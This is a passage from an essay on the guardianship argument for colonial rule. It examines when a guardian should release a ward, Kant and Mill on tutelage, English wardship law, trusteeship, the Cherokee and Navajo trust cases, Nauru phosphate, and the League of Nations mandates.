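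Suppose the guardian thinks the probability that the people is ready is *p*. The expected cost of releasing it now is (1 − *p*) × C1, and the expected cost of holding on is *p* × C2. Release is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the guardian should stop ruling as soon as the people is more likely than not to be ready. But the people bears most of C2, the harm of being ruled too long, so the guardian may feel only part of it. The guardian's officials may also be blamed for a massacre that follows their departure. The table shows how this changes the decision when each mistake actually does 90 units of harm.

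| Guardian | C1 as the guardian feels it | C2 as the guardian feels it | Releases when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels both costs in full | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Feels a ninth of C2 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Gains from holding on | 90 | −10 | Never |

If the people is 80% likely to be ready, the first guardian leaves and the second stays. They agree about the people, and both may be honest. The third stays even when the people is certainly ready, because leaving would then bring it no loss but staying would still bring it a gain.

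A guardian can also go wrong by making this calculation one year at a time. Independence is hard to reverse, while holding on seems to do only the harm of another year's delay. If a premature release would do twenty times as much harm as a year's delay, the guardian will wait until it is about 95% sure the people are ready. Waiting makes sense if the extra year will make them readier or show whether they are ready already. If it will do neither, the guardian will face the same choice every year, so it should count the harm of holding on permanently.

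### Why evidence seldom corrects the guardian

A careful guardian might watch a people for signs that it is ready to govern itself. A sign should change the guardian's estimate only if it is more or less likely when the people is ready than when it is not. Most of what a colonial governor could see fails this test. A province with a strong garrison will probably be quiet whether or not its inhabitants could govern themselves. If they riot, they may be incapable of keeping order, or they may be capable and angry that nobody lets them try.

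An impartial guardian would learn little from either the quiet or the riot. A guardian that already believes the people are immature can find support in both, by crediting the quiet to its own rule and treating the riot as proof that its rule is needed. It can dismiss protest in the same way, as Sepúlveda did when he compared the Indians' hatred of their conquerors to a naughty boy's hatred of his teacher.

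In *Swarajya*, a speech on self-rule, the Indian nationalist Tilak (1916) described losing faith that evidence would persuade the British. He and others had once assumed that the administration, being foreign, did not know the facts and would put matters right if five or ten prominent men explained them. Fifty years of complaints had ended this belief. The officials still said that Indians lacked knowledge, and they ignored even figures that Indians had taken from the government's own reports. Tilak was a campaigner speaking to a cheering crowd, and he admitted that the British had built roads and railways better than earlier rulers would have. But the Civil Service Commissioners' refusal to accept Banerjea's age suggests that he was not inventing the problem.

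How well a people governs itself would be more informative evidence. *Towards Home Rule*, an Indian tract on fitness for self-rule, lists what a self-governing nation has to do: defend its borders, keep order, raise taxes and spend them well, make and enforce laws, and provide schools, sanitation and roads. An observer could check how well a people does each of these, but only after the ruling power has let it try.

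### Guardians who keep their wards afraid to walk

A guardian can also create the incapacity it observes, as Mill thought a good despot would. In his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant defined nonage as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He thought most people remained in this condition long after nature had freed them from it, partly because self-appointed guardians encouraged them to.

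In Kant's account, guardians first make their wards, whom he calls "domestic cattle", stupid and stop them from taking a single step without leading-strings. Then they warn them that walking alone is dangerous. Kant thought the danger was not very great, since the wards would learn to walk after a few falls, but the sight of someone falling frightens the rest. The ward really does become incapable, because he has "never been permitted to try". Mill later recommended leading-strings as a way of teaching people to walk, whereas Kant thought guardians used them to keep people from learning.

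Kant's essay does not fit colonized peoples exactly. He was writing mainly about religion, and he called nonage "self-imposed" when people had the understanding but lacked the courage to use it. He blamed laziness and cowardice. A farmer who obeys a foreign governor because the governor has soldiers is not lazy and may not be a coward. Kant also did not consistently support these peoples. Williams (2014) recounts in *Colonialism in Kant's Political Philosophy* that Kant endorsed a racial hierarchy in the 1780s and criticized European colonialism in the 1790s.

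In *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793), Kant objected to the saying that a people struggling for legal freedom, or a landowner's bondmen, are not yet "ripe for freedom". If that were a reason to wait, he argued, freedom would never come, because people ripen for it only by being free. He expected their first attempts to be crude, and to leave them in more pain and danger than when others had commanded and looked after them. He did not condemn rulers whose circumstances forced them to postpone freedom, but he rejected the principle that unfitness justifies withholding it indefinitely.

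If people learn to govern by governing, a guardian has to hand over real decisions, including some that the people may get wrong. The guardian can do this gradually, just as trainee surgeons don't operate alone on their first day, but trainees do eventually have to operate. A council whose advice the governor can ignore gives its members little practice. Without practice, a people will hardly become readier however long the guardian waits, so the guardian loses the usual reason for waiting.

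Kwame Nkrumah, the elected leader of the Gold Coast, a British colony in West Africa, went further in *Today we are here to claim this right to our independence* (Nkrumah, 1953), where he asked the colony's assembly to call for independence. He denied that a people's right to decide its own destiny depends on its "degree of social development". The only test he accepted was whether a people was ready to take on the responsibility of ruling itself, and he asked who but the people could judge that. He added that his own people were "ripe for freedom", a phrase Kant had found unhelpful.

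A six-year-old may also say he is ready to drive a car, and his parents are right to ignore him because he is six. A governor can rightly dismiss a nation of adults in the same way only if he has already shown that they resemble six-year-olds, which is what premise 2 claims.

It is harder to say who speaks for a people than who speaks for one person. Nkrumah's opponents at home distrusted him, and Britain insisted on another election before it would leave. His party won in 1956, and the colony became independent as Ghana the following year. An election shows what the people want, though it does not measure their political skill, and the colonial power does not judge their answer. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that inadequate preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

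### "Not yet"

Dipesh Chakrabarty, a historian of South Asia, describes in *Provincializing Europe* (2000) how Europeans placed colonized peoples in an "imaginary waiting room of history". His main example is Mill. In his reading, Mill thought that all peoples were heading for self-government and that some would get there first, which in practice meant telling the others to wait.

Chakrabarty contrasts this "not yet" with the "now" of twentieth-century independence movements. The leaders of these movements needed mass support, so they brought in peasants and unskilled workers, who by Mill's standards were even less prepared than the leaders. The leaders could hardly ask these people to join the struggle and then tell them they were unfit to vote.

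Illiteracy was the most plausible reason for making Indians wait. Mill had written that universal teaching must come before universal suffrage. In 1931 the Indian Franchise Committee, which had several Indian members, accepted votes for all adults as an ideal but regarded illiteracy as a very large obstacle. Less than twenty years later, independent India gave every adult the vote. *The science of childhood and the pedagogy of the state* (Sriprakash, Sutoris and Myers, 2019) puts the 1951 literacy rate at 18.3% overall and 8.9% among women.

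India's later history is strong evidence that Mill was wrong about this. Its elections have continued, except for a period in the 1970s when Indira Gandhi governed under emergency powers, and in 1977 a largely illiterate electorate voted her out. India's example is enough to show that a country does not need mass literacy before it can be a democracy, though literacy may still make a difference.

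In 1916 Tilak complained that officials had no money for schools but could pay the head of a district 2,500 rupees a month. A guardian that makes literacy the test of readiness and also decides how many schools to build can keep literacy low, and so delay its own departure, by building few.

Chakrabarty does not think it absurd to measure how modern a country's politics are. Anyone who defines political modernity can reasonably say that some people have less of it than others. But a low score does not show that someone else should govern them in the meantime. On the eve of independence, the philosopher Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan told India's Constituent Assembly that Indians had had a republican tradition from the beginning of their history. Chakrabarty sees this as a rejection of the idea that Indians had to wait until they were ready to rule themselves. Radhakrishnan's claim stretches the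 history, since kings ruled most of India for most of that time. It also still suggests that a people needs a suitable past to qualify for self-rule.

### The young state

The comparison with children continued after independence. Sriprakash and her co-authors studied educators, psychologists and child-welfare campaigners in India in the 1950s, and found that they often linked the growing child with the young state. Both were supposed to reach maturity with proper tutelage.

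One of these psychologists was an American, Lois Barclay Murphy, who did research at an institute in Ahmedabad between 1950 and 1955. She watched a boy of seven and a half, whose father had gone to London to study, playing with toy trains. He announced, "I am the driver." Murphy took this to mean that a child in a changing world feels he must take charge, and she thought that children who tried were bound to fail. Sriprakash and colleagues find it difficult not to read her conclusions as metaphors for a nation that the British had called unready for self-rule.

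That is their interpretation, and a boy with a toy train is weak evidence for it. Murphy's remarks about adults are stronger evidence. She wrote that Indians had grown up under an authoritarian order made up of British dominance, caste and the joint family. She thought they might be "at sea, rudderless, lost" without it, and that some had given way to "primitive" aggression during independence and partition. She described the end of colonial rule mainly as the loss of a familiar authority, much as one might describe a child's loss of a parent.

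Indian reformers also spoke of guiding people, though some were wary of it. Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, the health minister, warned in 1955 that depending too much on government had often held back independent and voluntary cooperation. She also worried that too much outside help for parents might disturb family life. Sriprakash and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the new psychology let educated Indians act as steady teachers of the masses, which restored a kind of paternalism.

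Chakrabarty notices the same attitude in the daily work of Indian government, where officials still treat the peasant as someone they must educate into a citizen. On election day, however, every adult already counts as a citizen, which is an important difference from colonial rule. An Indian official in 1955 might have thought of villagers as pupils, but they could vote against his minister whether or not he thought they had grown up.

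### Whether a guardian can bind itself

Someone who still favours temporary tutelage could agree that a guardian is a poor judge of when it should leave, and propose taking that decision away from it. The guardian could set a date in advance, hand over power in stages, or let an outsider decide.

A fixed date for independence works like an age of majority, since it arrives whatever the guardian thinks of the ward. Kant held that an agreement to perpetual guardianship over people's beliefs would be void, but he allowed a provisional arrangement for a short and definite time, provided that everyone remained free to publish criticisms of it. In 1916 the United States Congress promised the Philippines independence as soon as the islands had a stable government, which left Americans to decide what counted as stable. In 1934 it instead provided for independence after a transition of about ten years.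 The Philippines became independent on schedule, on 4 July 1946, even though Japan had occupied the islands for much of the Second World War.

A date for independence can also be badly chosen. In February 1947 Britain said it would leave India by June 1948, then moved its departure up to August 1947. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the violence that accompanied partition. Historians disagree about how many lives a slower departure would have saved, but C1 is clearly not always a guardian's excuse. A useful date allows time for practical preparations, such as settling borders and dividing an army, and the guardian cannot postpone it alone.

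Handing over power in stages gives people practice while limiting the damage from early mistakes. The tasks in *Towards Home Rule* could serve as the stages. But each stage has to include the means to do the job. Under the reforms that followed Montagu's announcement, Indian ministers in the provinces took charge of education and public health, while British governors kept control of finance and the police. A minister who cannot decide how much to spend on schools gets limited practice in running them, and his results are weak evidence of his ability. The guardian would also have to state the test for each stage beforehand, set a standard its own country could meet, and give up the power to reverse a stage.

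An outside judge would need to have nothing to gain from the answer, which rules out a panel of other colonial powers. The judge would also have to hear from the people directly, not only through the guardian's reports, and be able to end the guardian's rule. If the judge could only recommend independence, the guardian would still decide whether to grant it.

All of these arrangements depend on somebody who can make the guardian keep its word. A state strong enough to govern another country can usually repeal its own promises. A well-meaning government might still bind itself in case its successors are less scrupulous, but a government that gains from staying has little reason to. Chiu and Taylor found the same gap in Mill's account of the self-extinguishing despot. In the Philippine case, Congress set a date for independence once keeping the colony had begun to cost influential Americans.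 Part of the pressure came from American farmers, who wanted to keep out Filipino sugar and coconut oil.

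## The guardian who profits from the ward

If Filipino sugar had made American farmers money instead of costing them money, they would probably have lobbied Congress to keep the Philippines. Premise 4, that the ruling power will use its position for the people's good, cannot depend on luck like this. A defender of empire has to explain what would make a guardian act for the ward's good even when it loses money by doing so.

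Most parents are restrained by love for their children, which was the restraint Locke relied on. They also usually live with their children, so they suffer too if they neglect the house. Grandparents, neighbours and teachers may notice that a child is hungry or bruised, and a court can take the child away. An imperial government was less restrained and more tempted to exploit the people it ruled. It often wanted their land, labour and trade, its officials eventually went home, and the courts were usually its own.

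### Wardship for sale

For several centuries English law let some guardians profit openly from children. Many landowners held their land by *knight service*, which meant they owed a lord military service for it. If one of them died and his heir was a boy under twenty-one or an unmarried girl under fourteen, the lord became the heir's guardian. He took the income from the land and never had to account for it. Originally the lord needed this money to pay for a substitute, because a child could not fight. Lords kept the right of wardship even after landowners began paying money instead of fighting.

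The lord could also choose the ward's husband or wife. A ward who refused a suitable match owed him whatever a jury thought the marriage was worth, and a ward who married without the lord's consent owed double. Lords sold these rights because they were valuable. In the thirteenth century the Earl of Lincoln gave Henry III 3,000 marks, or £2,000, so that his eldest daughter could marry the king's ward Richard de Clare.

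The king was lord to the greatest landowners, so he had the most valuable wards. Henry VII's officials paid informers to find heirs whom the Crown could claim, and in 1540 Henry VIII set up the Court of Wards to manage the wardships. The Crown generally sold a wardship to the highest bidder or gave it to a courtier, and a widow might have to buy the wardship of her own son. Buyers had only until the heir came of age to recover their money. The Elizabethan statesman Sir Thomas Smith recorded the complaint that heirs came into their inheritance to find the woods ruined, the houses fallen down and the fields ploughed until they were barren. They then owed a fee of half a year's income to get their land back.

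Parliament ended these wardships in 1646, during the Civil War, and confirmed the change after the monarchy returned. In the preamble to the *Tenures Abolition Act 1660*, it complained that the Court of Wards had harmed the kingdom much more than it had benefited the king. Parliament still gave the king another source of revenue as compensation, which he would not have needed if he had been looking after the heirs purely for their own sake.

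A lord could sell his wardship, but a guardian named in a father's will could not. According to a passage in *14 Tex. 81*, an 1855 Texas case, this was because the lord's guardianship existed more for his benefit than for the ward's, while the other guardian held a personal trust. Colonial powers also traded the peoples they ruled. In the 1898 treaty that ended the Spanish-American War, Spain handed over the Philippines and the United States paid it $20 million. The negotiators refused to hear the Filipinos' envoy, Felipe Agoncillo.

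### The uncle who could not inherit

English law treated other children far better. Many families held land by *socage*, in return for a fixed rent or some other definite, non-military service. In *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone explains that the guardian of a child with socage land was the nearest relative who could not possibly inherit it. If the land had come from the child's father, the guardian might be the mother's brother. The rule was meant to ensure "that there may be no temptation, nor even suspicion of temptation", to abuse the trust.

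Roman law instead made the next heir the child's guardian, on the theory that he would take the best care of an estate he expected to own. Blackstone objected that this guardian would also gain from the child's death, and earlier English lawyers had compared the Roman rule to handing a lamb to a wolf.

The English socage rule barred uncles on the father's side from guardianship because they might inherit, so nobody had to judge their characters. Many defenders of empire relied on the character of colonial officials, who were sometimes honest and hard-working. But a country that hopes to profit from a people's land resembles the uncle who might inherit, and the rule would have excluded it however honourable its officials were.

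Guardians also faced legal checks after taking charge of a ward. At fourteen, a child with a socage guardian could usually choose a new one. When a ward came of age, the guardian had to account for everything done on the ward's behalf and pay for any losses caused by neglect. Before then, the Court of Chancery could punish or remove a guardian, and Blackstone notes that many guardians of large estates protected themselves by presenting accounts to the court every year. A colonized people generally had no comparable court where it could bring a case against its rulers.

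### Responsibility to the governed

In the eighteenth chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill wrote that foreign rulers who do not even aim to improve their subjects are "selfish usurpers", as criminal as any ambitious conqueror. But he did not think good intentions were enough. He argued that responsibility to the governed "is the greatest of all securities for good government", while responsibility to somebody else "is as likely to produce evil as good".

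Mill thought that putting a minister who answered to Parliament in charge of India was about the worst way to govern it. Many people in Britain expected this to work well because such ministers governed Britain well. British voters suffer if a minister ruins British farming, so they have a reason to find out what he did and remove him. If he ruins farming in Bengal, the people there cannot remove him, and British voters may never hear of it. Mill compared officials in this position to the agents of an absent master, who may punish them severely but often for the wrong things.

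Mill expected British voters to interfere in India mainly in two harmful ways. One was to push English ideas on Indians. Many people in England wanted government schools to teach the Bible to any pupil who asked. Mill accepted that they meant to be fair, but he thought Hindu parents would never believe the lessons were voluntary, just as an English Protestant would not trust a Catholic school that promised not to convert his children.

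Mill also thought that voters at home tended to side with English settlers, who shared their language and had friends and newspapers in Britain. He believed that people who go to a conquered country to make their fortunes need restraint more than anyone else. He noted that the Spanish crown had sincerely tried to protect the peoples of the Americas from its colonists, and doubted that it would have tried if it had answered to Spanish public opinion. Even British sympathy for Indians tended to go to the wrong people, because deposed princes and rich landlords could find advocates in London and poor farmers could not.

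Mill supported the empire, yet his point is a strong argument against premise 4. If accountability to the people is the best protection against bad government, a despot's subjects lack that protection by definition. Mill credited Parliament's supervision only with forcing officials to defend themselves in public, where at least one or two listeners might understand the subject.

### Mill's intermediate body

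Mill's remedy was a permanent body of specialists between the ruling country and the people it ruled, a role he thought the East India Company had filled in its last years. The home government could inspect the body's work and veto its decisions, but not govern the dependency itself. Officials would join young, by competitive examination, and earn promotion by doing the work. The body's only duty would be to the governed, whose case it would argue in London, and it would have as little chance as possible of profiting from misrule.

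Like the socage rule, the proposal tries to find a guardian with nothing to gain from the ward. One advantage is that an official who will spend thirty years administering Indian land tenure has more reason to learn about it than a minister who may lose office next year. Another is that strict limits on private trade and gifts can stop many kinds of corruption.

But officials who cannot profit from governing badly still profit from being employed to govern. Their salaries, promotions and reputations depend on the people needing them, so they have a reason to believe that the people do. Mill made this worse by reserving the higher posts for men who had risen through the service. He saw that any service develops its own prejudices, so he wanted the Viceroy to come from outside it. That might prevent favouritism in promotions, but a Viceroy from England was unlikely to ask whether the service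 should exist.

Foreign rulers may also lack the knowledge to govern well. Mill admitted that foreign officials depend on local informants, do not know whom to trust, and tend to trust the people who flatter them. So even an official with no financial interest in India could govern it badly, and his subjects could not vote him out.

The body would also have been weak, because it could plead with the home government but not overrule it. It could protect the people only when London was willing to listen. Giving the people a court that could remove the body, or an assembly that could refuse it money, would have protected them much better. But that would have made the body responsible to the people it governed, and Mill thought they were not ready for that. He conceded that "real good government" was impossible under these conditions and that he was choosing between imperfect arrangements.

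### Three guardians and their accounts

In 1831 the United States Supreme Court compared the relation of Native American tribes to the federal government with that of a ward to a guardian. The government still holds about 11 million acres in trust for individual Native Americans. It collects the money from grazing, timber, oil and minerals on this land and is supposed to pass it on to the owners. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, and other account holders sued the government to make it account for the money.

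The Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012) reports that the government admitted it did not know exactly how many accounts it was supposed to manage, or the correct balance of each one. The Treasury had allowed the destruction of documents more than six years and seven months old. In 1999 a federal judge ruled that the officials in charge had breached their duties. When he ordered a detailed accounting in 2003, Congress did what an ordinary guardian cannot do and changed the law during the ward's lawsuit. Within weeks, it suspended any obligation to carry out the accounting until the end of 2004 at the latest, because the work might cost more than $6 billion.

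Nobody ever established how much was missing. The account holders calculated a shortfall of $3.6 billion over 122 years, and wanted another $43.4 billion for the benefit they said the government had gained from using the money. A second judge rejected their method in 2008 and awarded $455.6 million. The following year an appeals court overturned his earlier ruling that a proper accounting was impossible, and the two sides settled that December for $3.4 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, $1.4 billion of this was for the account holders and $2 billion was for consolidating land that inheritance had split into tiny shares. The Department of the Interior's *Interior and Justice Department Announce Settlement of Cobell Lawsuit* (2009) put the number of individual accounts at more than 300,000.

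The case is better evidence of neglect than of theft. The government could not tell account holders how much money they had, as a bank like the one Cobell helped to found presumably could. But some of the money that never reached individual accounts belonged to tribes or other recipients, and a settlement does not prove the claims behind it. A guardian can still gain from neglect, because careful bookkeeping costs money.

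Nauru, a Pacific island of about 21 square kilometres, had some of the world's best phosphate, which farmers use as fertilizer. Australia took the island from Germany in 1914 and later administered it for itself, Britain and New Zealand. The three governments owned the mines and supplied the phosphate to their own farmers at roughly the cost of producing it. Nauruans received a small royalty. By independence in 1968, mining had stripped about a third of the island down to pinnacles of coral.

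Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice in 1989 for the cost of restoring the land mined for phosphate before independence. The court ruled in 1992 that it could hear most of the case, and in 1993 Australia settled for A$107 million without accepting that it was responsible. The court therefore never decided whether Australia had broken its obligations. Australia still had a conflict of interest, because its government was responsible for getting Nauruans a good price for the phosphate and was also one of the buyers.

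In Queensland, under an 1897 law and its later amendments, officials called protectors controlled the employment of many Aboriginal people. Employers paid much of a worker's wages to the protector, who was often the local policeman, and the worker had to ask his permission to spend the money. The policy was meant partly to protect workers, since some employers cheated them or paid them in opium. But the state also used some of the money to run Aboriginal settlements that it would otherwise have had to fund itself. In 2019 Queensland agreed to pay A$190 million to settle a class action over the wages, led by Hans Pearson, a former stockman.

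Locke had argued that not even a father could take what his child earned. Blackstone allowed a father the benefit of his children's labour while they lived with him and he supported them. But Queensland's protectors controlled the wages of adults who supported themselves.

### Whether mixed motives matter

A defender of empire can reply that a guardian does not have to be selfless, since surgeons charge for operations and still cure people. An empire that wants to trade with a people has reason to build harbours, suppress banditry and fight epidemics, just as the Roman heir had reason to mend the barns. Three cases chosen because they were scandals do not show that foreign rule is usually harmful.

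This is right as far as it goes, since a selfish ruler can do a lot of good when its interests and the people's coincide. A surgeon's patients, however, can get a second opinion, go elsewhere or sue. The defender also needs more than the absence of harm, because a guardian is supposed to put the ward's good first. Suppose a colonial government can afford only one of two projects, with these gains:

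| Project | Gain to the ruling country | Gain to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Railway from the mine to the port | 10 | 4 |
| Village schools and wells | 1 | 9 |

A selfish government builds the railway, which leaves the people better off by 4 than if it had built nothing, but worse off by 5 than under an honest guardian. The railway therefore doesn't show whether the government was honest, although defenders of empire often pointed to railways.

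More useful evidence comes from decisions in which the ruler could gain only at the people's expense. Historians can compare the price a colonial government paid for a crop with the price elsewhere, or the wages it allowed with those of free workers doing the same job. They can check whether it taxed settlers as heavily as everyone else, and whether it published its accounts. To find out how often rulers put the people first, they would have to do this for many colonies, including ones with little worth taking.

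When Nauruans took over their phosphate industry in 1970, they began charging much more than their guardians had paid, which suggests that the old price had suited the buyers. Nauru's own governments then continued the mining and lost much of the money through bad investments and extravagance. A defender of guardianship could fairly say that self-rule did not protect the island either, but Nauruans could vote those governments out and did so several times.

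## Rule over a people as a trust

Nauruans had never been able to vote Australia out. Defenders of empire who worried about selfish guardians usually proposed a different safeguard, making the ruling power a trustee. A *fiduciary* is someone legally or morally bound to use power over another's affairs only for that other's benefit. *Trusteeship* is rule over a people presented as a fiduciary duty to them. If the duty is real, premise 4 no longer depends on the ruler's good nature, because a ruler who exploits the people is breaking the law.

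### What a trustee owes

Trustees, guardians, lawyers and company directors are all fiduciaries in private law. The details vary, but a trustee normally has five duties:

1. **Loyalty:** act only in the beneficiary's interests.
2. **No unauthorized profit:** keep nothing gained from the position unless the trust, the beneficiary or the law allows it.
3. **No conflict of interest:** stay out of situations where a private interest, or a duty to someone else, pulls the other way.
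4. **Care:** manage the property as a prudent person would.
5. **Account:** keep records and show them to the beneficiary.

Courts apply the rule on profit strictly. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a trustee held a lease of the profits of Romford market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor made the trustee hand over the lease and the profits, although the child could not have got the lease and nobody had proved fraud. The Lord Chancellor feared that if trustees could keep such leases, few would be renewed for children. By this standard, a colonial government could not keep the profits of a mine on the grounds that the inhabitants had no means of working it.

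Beneficiaries can enforce these duties by demanding accounts, suing, or asking a court to replace the trustee, and a child can do all this through an adult. In England, adult beneficiaries can also end a trust if they all agree. The leading case, *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), concerned East India Company stock that a man had left in trust for a boy until the boy turned twenty-five. He asked for it at twenty-one, and the court let him have it without considering whether the trustees would have managed it better.

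A government that calls itself a trustee should be able to say who can demand an account of its conduct, who can sue it and who can remove it.

### Burke and the East India Company

In 1783 the British politician Charles James Fox proposed to transfer the government of India from the East India Company's directors to commissioners chosen by Parliament. His opponents objected that this would violate the Company's charter. Edmund Burke, in *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the 1st December 1783*, replied that Magna Carta restrained power, while the Company's charter created it.

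Burke granted that the Company had bought its rights honestly. But he argued that people are naturally equal, so anyone who holds political power over others must ultimately use it for their benefit. He considered such power a trust, so its holder is accountable for its use, and the trust ends when the holder departs substantially from its purpose. Parliament had sold authority to the Company, he said, but could not sell its own duty to control how the Company used that authority.

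He did not think every abuse justified removing a trustee, since all governments commit some. To justify removal, the abuse had to affect something important and be great, habitual and incurable while the Company remained as it was.

Burke's argument did not depend on comparing Indians with children. He described them as a people "for ages civilized and cultivated" while the British were still in the woods, and compared India's princes with those of Germany. He still ranked peoples, contrasting Indians with the "gangs of savages" he believed lived in South America. But the people in India he described as immature were the British. In another part of the speech, printed as *Speech in Commons on India, 1783*, he complained that "young men (boys almost)" governed the country. He said they were no worse than the boys whom schoolmasters were whipping in England, but that they had power before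 they could handle it and took their fortunes home before they had learned any principles.

*In Praise of Edmund Burke's Speech on Fox's East India Bill* (2020) treats Burke's use of the word "trust" as the root of a "benevolent paternalism". That is partly right, since Burke did not propose to let Indians choose their rulers. But he also considered Parliament's authority a trust, and he presumably did not regard the people of Britain as children.

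Burke's plan was weak because it made the Company answer only to Parliament. He saw the difficulty himself, saying that Indian complaints were lost over a "remote and unhearing ocean" while men who had plundered India came home, married into British families and sat in Parliament. Mill later made the same point about rulers who are responsible to people other than those they govern. Fox's bill failed in the House of Lords after George III let it be known that he would regard its supporters as enemies. Burke then spent years prosecuting Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, before the Lords, who acquitted him in 1795.

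### The Cherokee Nation and its guardian

In 1831 the Cherokee Nation asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop Georgia from enforcing laws that abolished Cherokee government and gave away Cherokee land by lottery. The Cherokees had courts, schools, a code of laws and a constitution with three branches of government. According to their complaint, President Andrew Jackson had told them he had no power to protect them from Georgia.

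Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that most of the judges accepted that the Cherokees were a distinct political society, "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself", which amounts to rejecting premise 2. Yet he also wrote that the tribes were "in a state of pupilage", and that their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". His evidence was that they relied on the government for protection, had agreed by treaty to let it control their trade, and called the President their Great Father. The anthropologist Raymond DeMallie interprets such kinship titles as diplomacy, not an admission of inferiority.

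Marshall then ruled that a tribe was not a "foreign state" under the Constitution and so "cannot maintain an action in the Courts of the United States". The Cherokees were therefore treated as dependent, like a ward, but were denied a hearing, even though an orphaned child could have sued through an adult.

The following year, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, Marshall interpreted the relationship differently, holding that a weaker nation does not give up its self-government by accepting a stronger one's protection. He also held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. The federal government still drove most of the Cherokees west in 1838 and 1839, and thousands died.

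Later judges used the comparison with wards to enlarge the guardian's power. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Court reasoned that the tribes' weakness gave the government a duty to protect them, and that the duty gave it power over them. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Court let Congress dispose of Kiowa, Comanche and Apache land even though a treaty required the consent of three-quarters of the men, which Congress did not have. The judges presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, which removed the need to examine its conduct as a court would examine a private trustee's accounts.

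In *Restoring Inaawendewin to the Trust Relationship*, the legal scholar Matthew Fletcher (2026) bases the duty on treaties rather than weakness. He explains that it began as a "duty of protection" that the United States accepted in those treaties and then largely ignored. On this account, a tribe is more like a party to a contract than a child, and it doesn't have to be incapable to hold the United States to its promise.

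### What a tribe can enforce today

Tribes can now sue the United States, and the Cobell case showed that individual account holders can too. The difficulty is proving that the government has a duty the courts will enforce.

In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Navajo Nation wanted the government to assess its water needs and make a plan to meet them, which might have included building pipelines and wells. *Supreme Court Keeps Navajo Nation Waiting for Water* (Smith, Farooq and Olalde, 2023) reports that the tribe's decades of negotiations with Arizona had failed. The Supreme Court ruled against the tribe by five votes to four. According to ELR's *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Court held that the treaty of 1868 reserved the water the reservation needed but did not oblige the government to take active steps to secure it. Willamette Law Online's *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023)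 explains that the Court recognized a "general trust relationship" with tribes but would not infer the duties of a conventional trustee from it. In his dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that the Navajo were making a much more modest request, that the government identify the water rights it held for them, which is close to asking a trustee for an account.

The majority had a serious reason for caution, since judges who invented trust duties could end up deciding how Congress spends money and who gets water in a desert. But the result is odd compared with a private trust. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in a later case, quotes the rule that the government owes a tribe enforceable duties "only to the extent it expressly accepts those responsibilities". A private trustee also accepts the position voluntarily, but he then owes loyalty and care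 whether or not he has agreed to each duty.

The later case came from the Winnemucca Indian Colony in Nevada. After its chairman was murdered in 2000, two factions claimed to be its government, and the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs recognized neither until late 2014. The colony argued that this had left it unable to protect its resources, and that the government should have stopped a developer from diverting its stream. The courts found no treaty, statute or regulation that created such a duty. The Department of Justice pointed out that the colony still had whatever water rights it had held before, and could itself enforce them against the developer. This is a fair answer today, but enforcing those rights would have been harder while the colony's guardian refused to recognize anyone as its government. Turtle Talk's *Fletcher in SCOTUSBlog* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear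 the case in October 2026. The refusal does not settle whether the government had a duty to act, especially as a lower court had also found that the colony sued too late.

A tribe does better in court when it can point to a specific law. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that a 1906 statute required the government to look after irrigation systems it held in trust for the Ute Indian Tribe. The tribe had alleged that the systems were in "a grave state of disrepair". Turtle Talk's *Winnemucca Indian Colony v. United States Cert Petition* reports that the Utes' suit over their water rights has since moved forward.

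The Supreme Court of Canada was less strict about this in *Guerin v The Queen* (1984). Canadian officials had leased land belonging to the Musqueam people of Vancouver to a golf club, on much worse terms than the Musqueam had agreed to. The court found a breach of fiduciary duty and upheld an award of C$10 million. It based the duty mainly on the Crown's control over the land, without requiring a statute to spell it out.

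No court can remove the United States as trustee, and many tribes would not want one to. When Congress ended its trust relationship with more than a hundred tribes, beginning in the 1950s, many of them lost land and services. Tribes had given up territory in exchange for protection, so a government that declared them grown up could also be escaping what it owed them. Many tribes would prefer a larger part in decisions. Romo-Buenrostro (2026) reports in *Tribes along the Colorado River are still fighting for their rights* that thirty tribes have claims along the river but no formal seat in the negotiations over it.

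### The sacred trust of civilization

After the First World War, the victors applied the idea of a trust to the territories they had taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire. The League of Nations declared in Article 22 of its Covenant that the well-being of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" was "a sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" would act as tutors to these peoples under a *mandate*, an authority to govern on the League's behalf.

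The drafters wrote stadial theory into the terms of the mandates, which depended partly on the stage of development a people were judged to have reached. Some former Ottoman communities received provisional recognition as independent nations, and their wishes were to be "a principal consideration" in choosing the mandatory power. In 1919 an American commission found strong opposition in Syria to French rule, but France still received the mandate. The peoples of Central Africa were promised neither recognition nor a say in who would govern them. South West Africa and some Pacific islands could be governed almost as part of the mandatory's own country, partly because they were small, thinly populated or remote. These features made the territories convenient to annex but did not show that their inhabitants were like children.

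Another term gave League members equal opportunities to trade in Central Africa. This might have helped the inhabitants by preventing the mandatory power from monopolizing their trade. But a private trustee who promised his colleagues access to a child's estate would have to show that the child benefited.

Still, the system was an improvement on ordinary colonial rule, because each mandatory power had to send the League an annual report, which a permanent commission examined. Inhabitants could later petition the League, but only through the government they were complaining about. The historian Susan Pedersen concludes in *The Guardians* (2015) that the League could not make the mandatory powers govern differently, but it did make them say they were. Those public claims had some value, since a government can be embarrassed when it breaks its promises.

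Some supporters of the trust still based it on the comparison with children. *White World Order, Black Power Politics* records that in 1930 John H. Harris praised the principle of the "Sacred Trust" as the basis for relations with "child races."

### Removing a trustee from South West Africa

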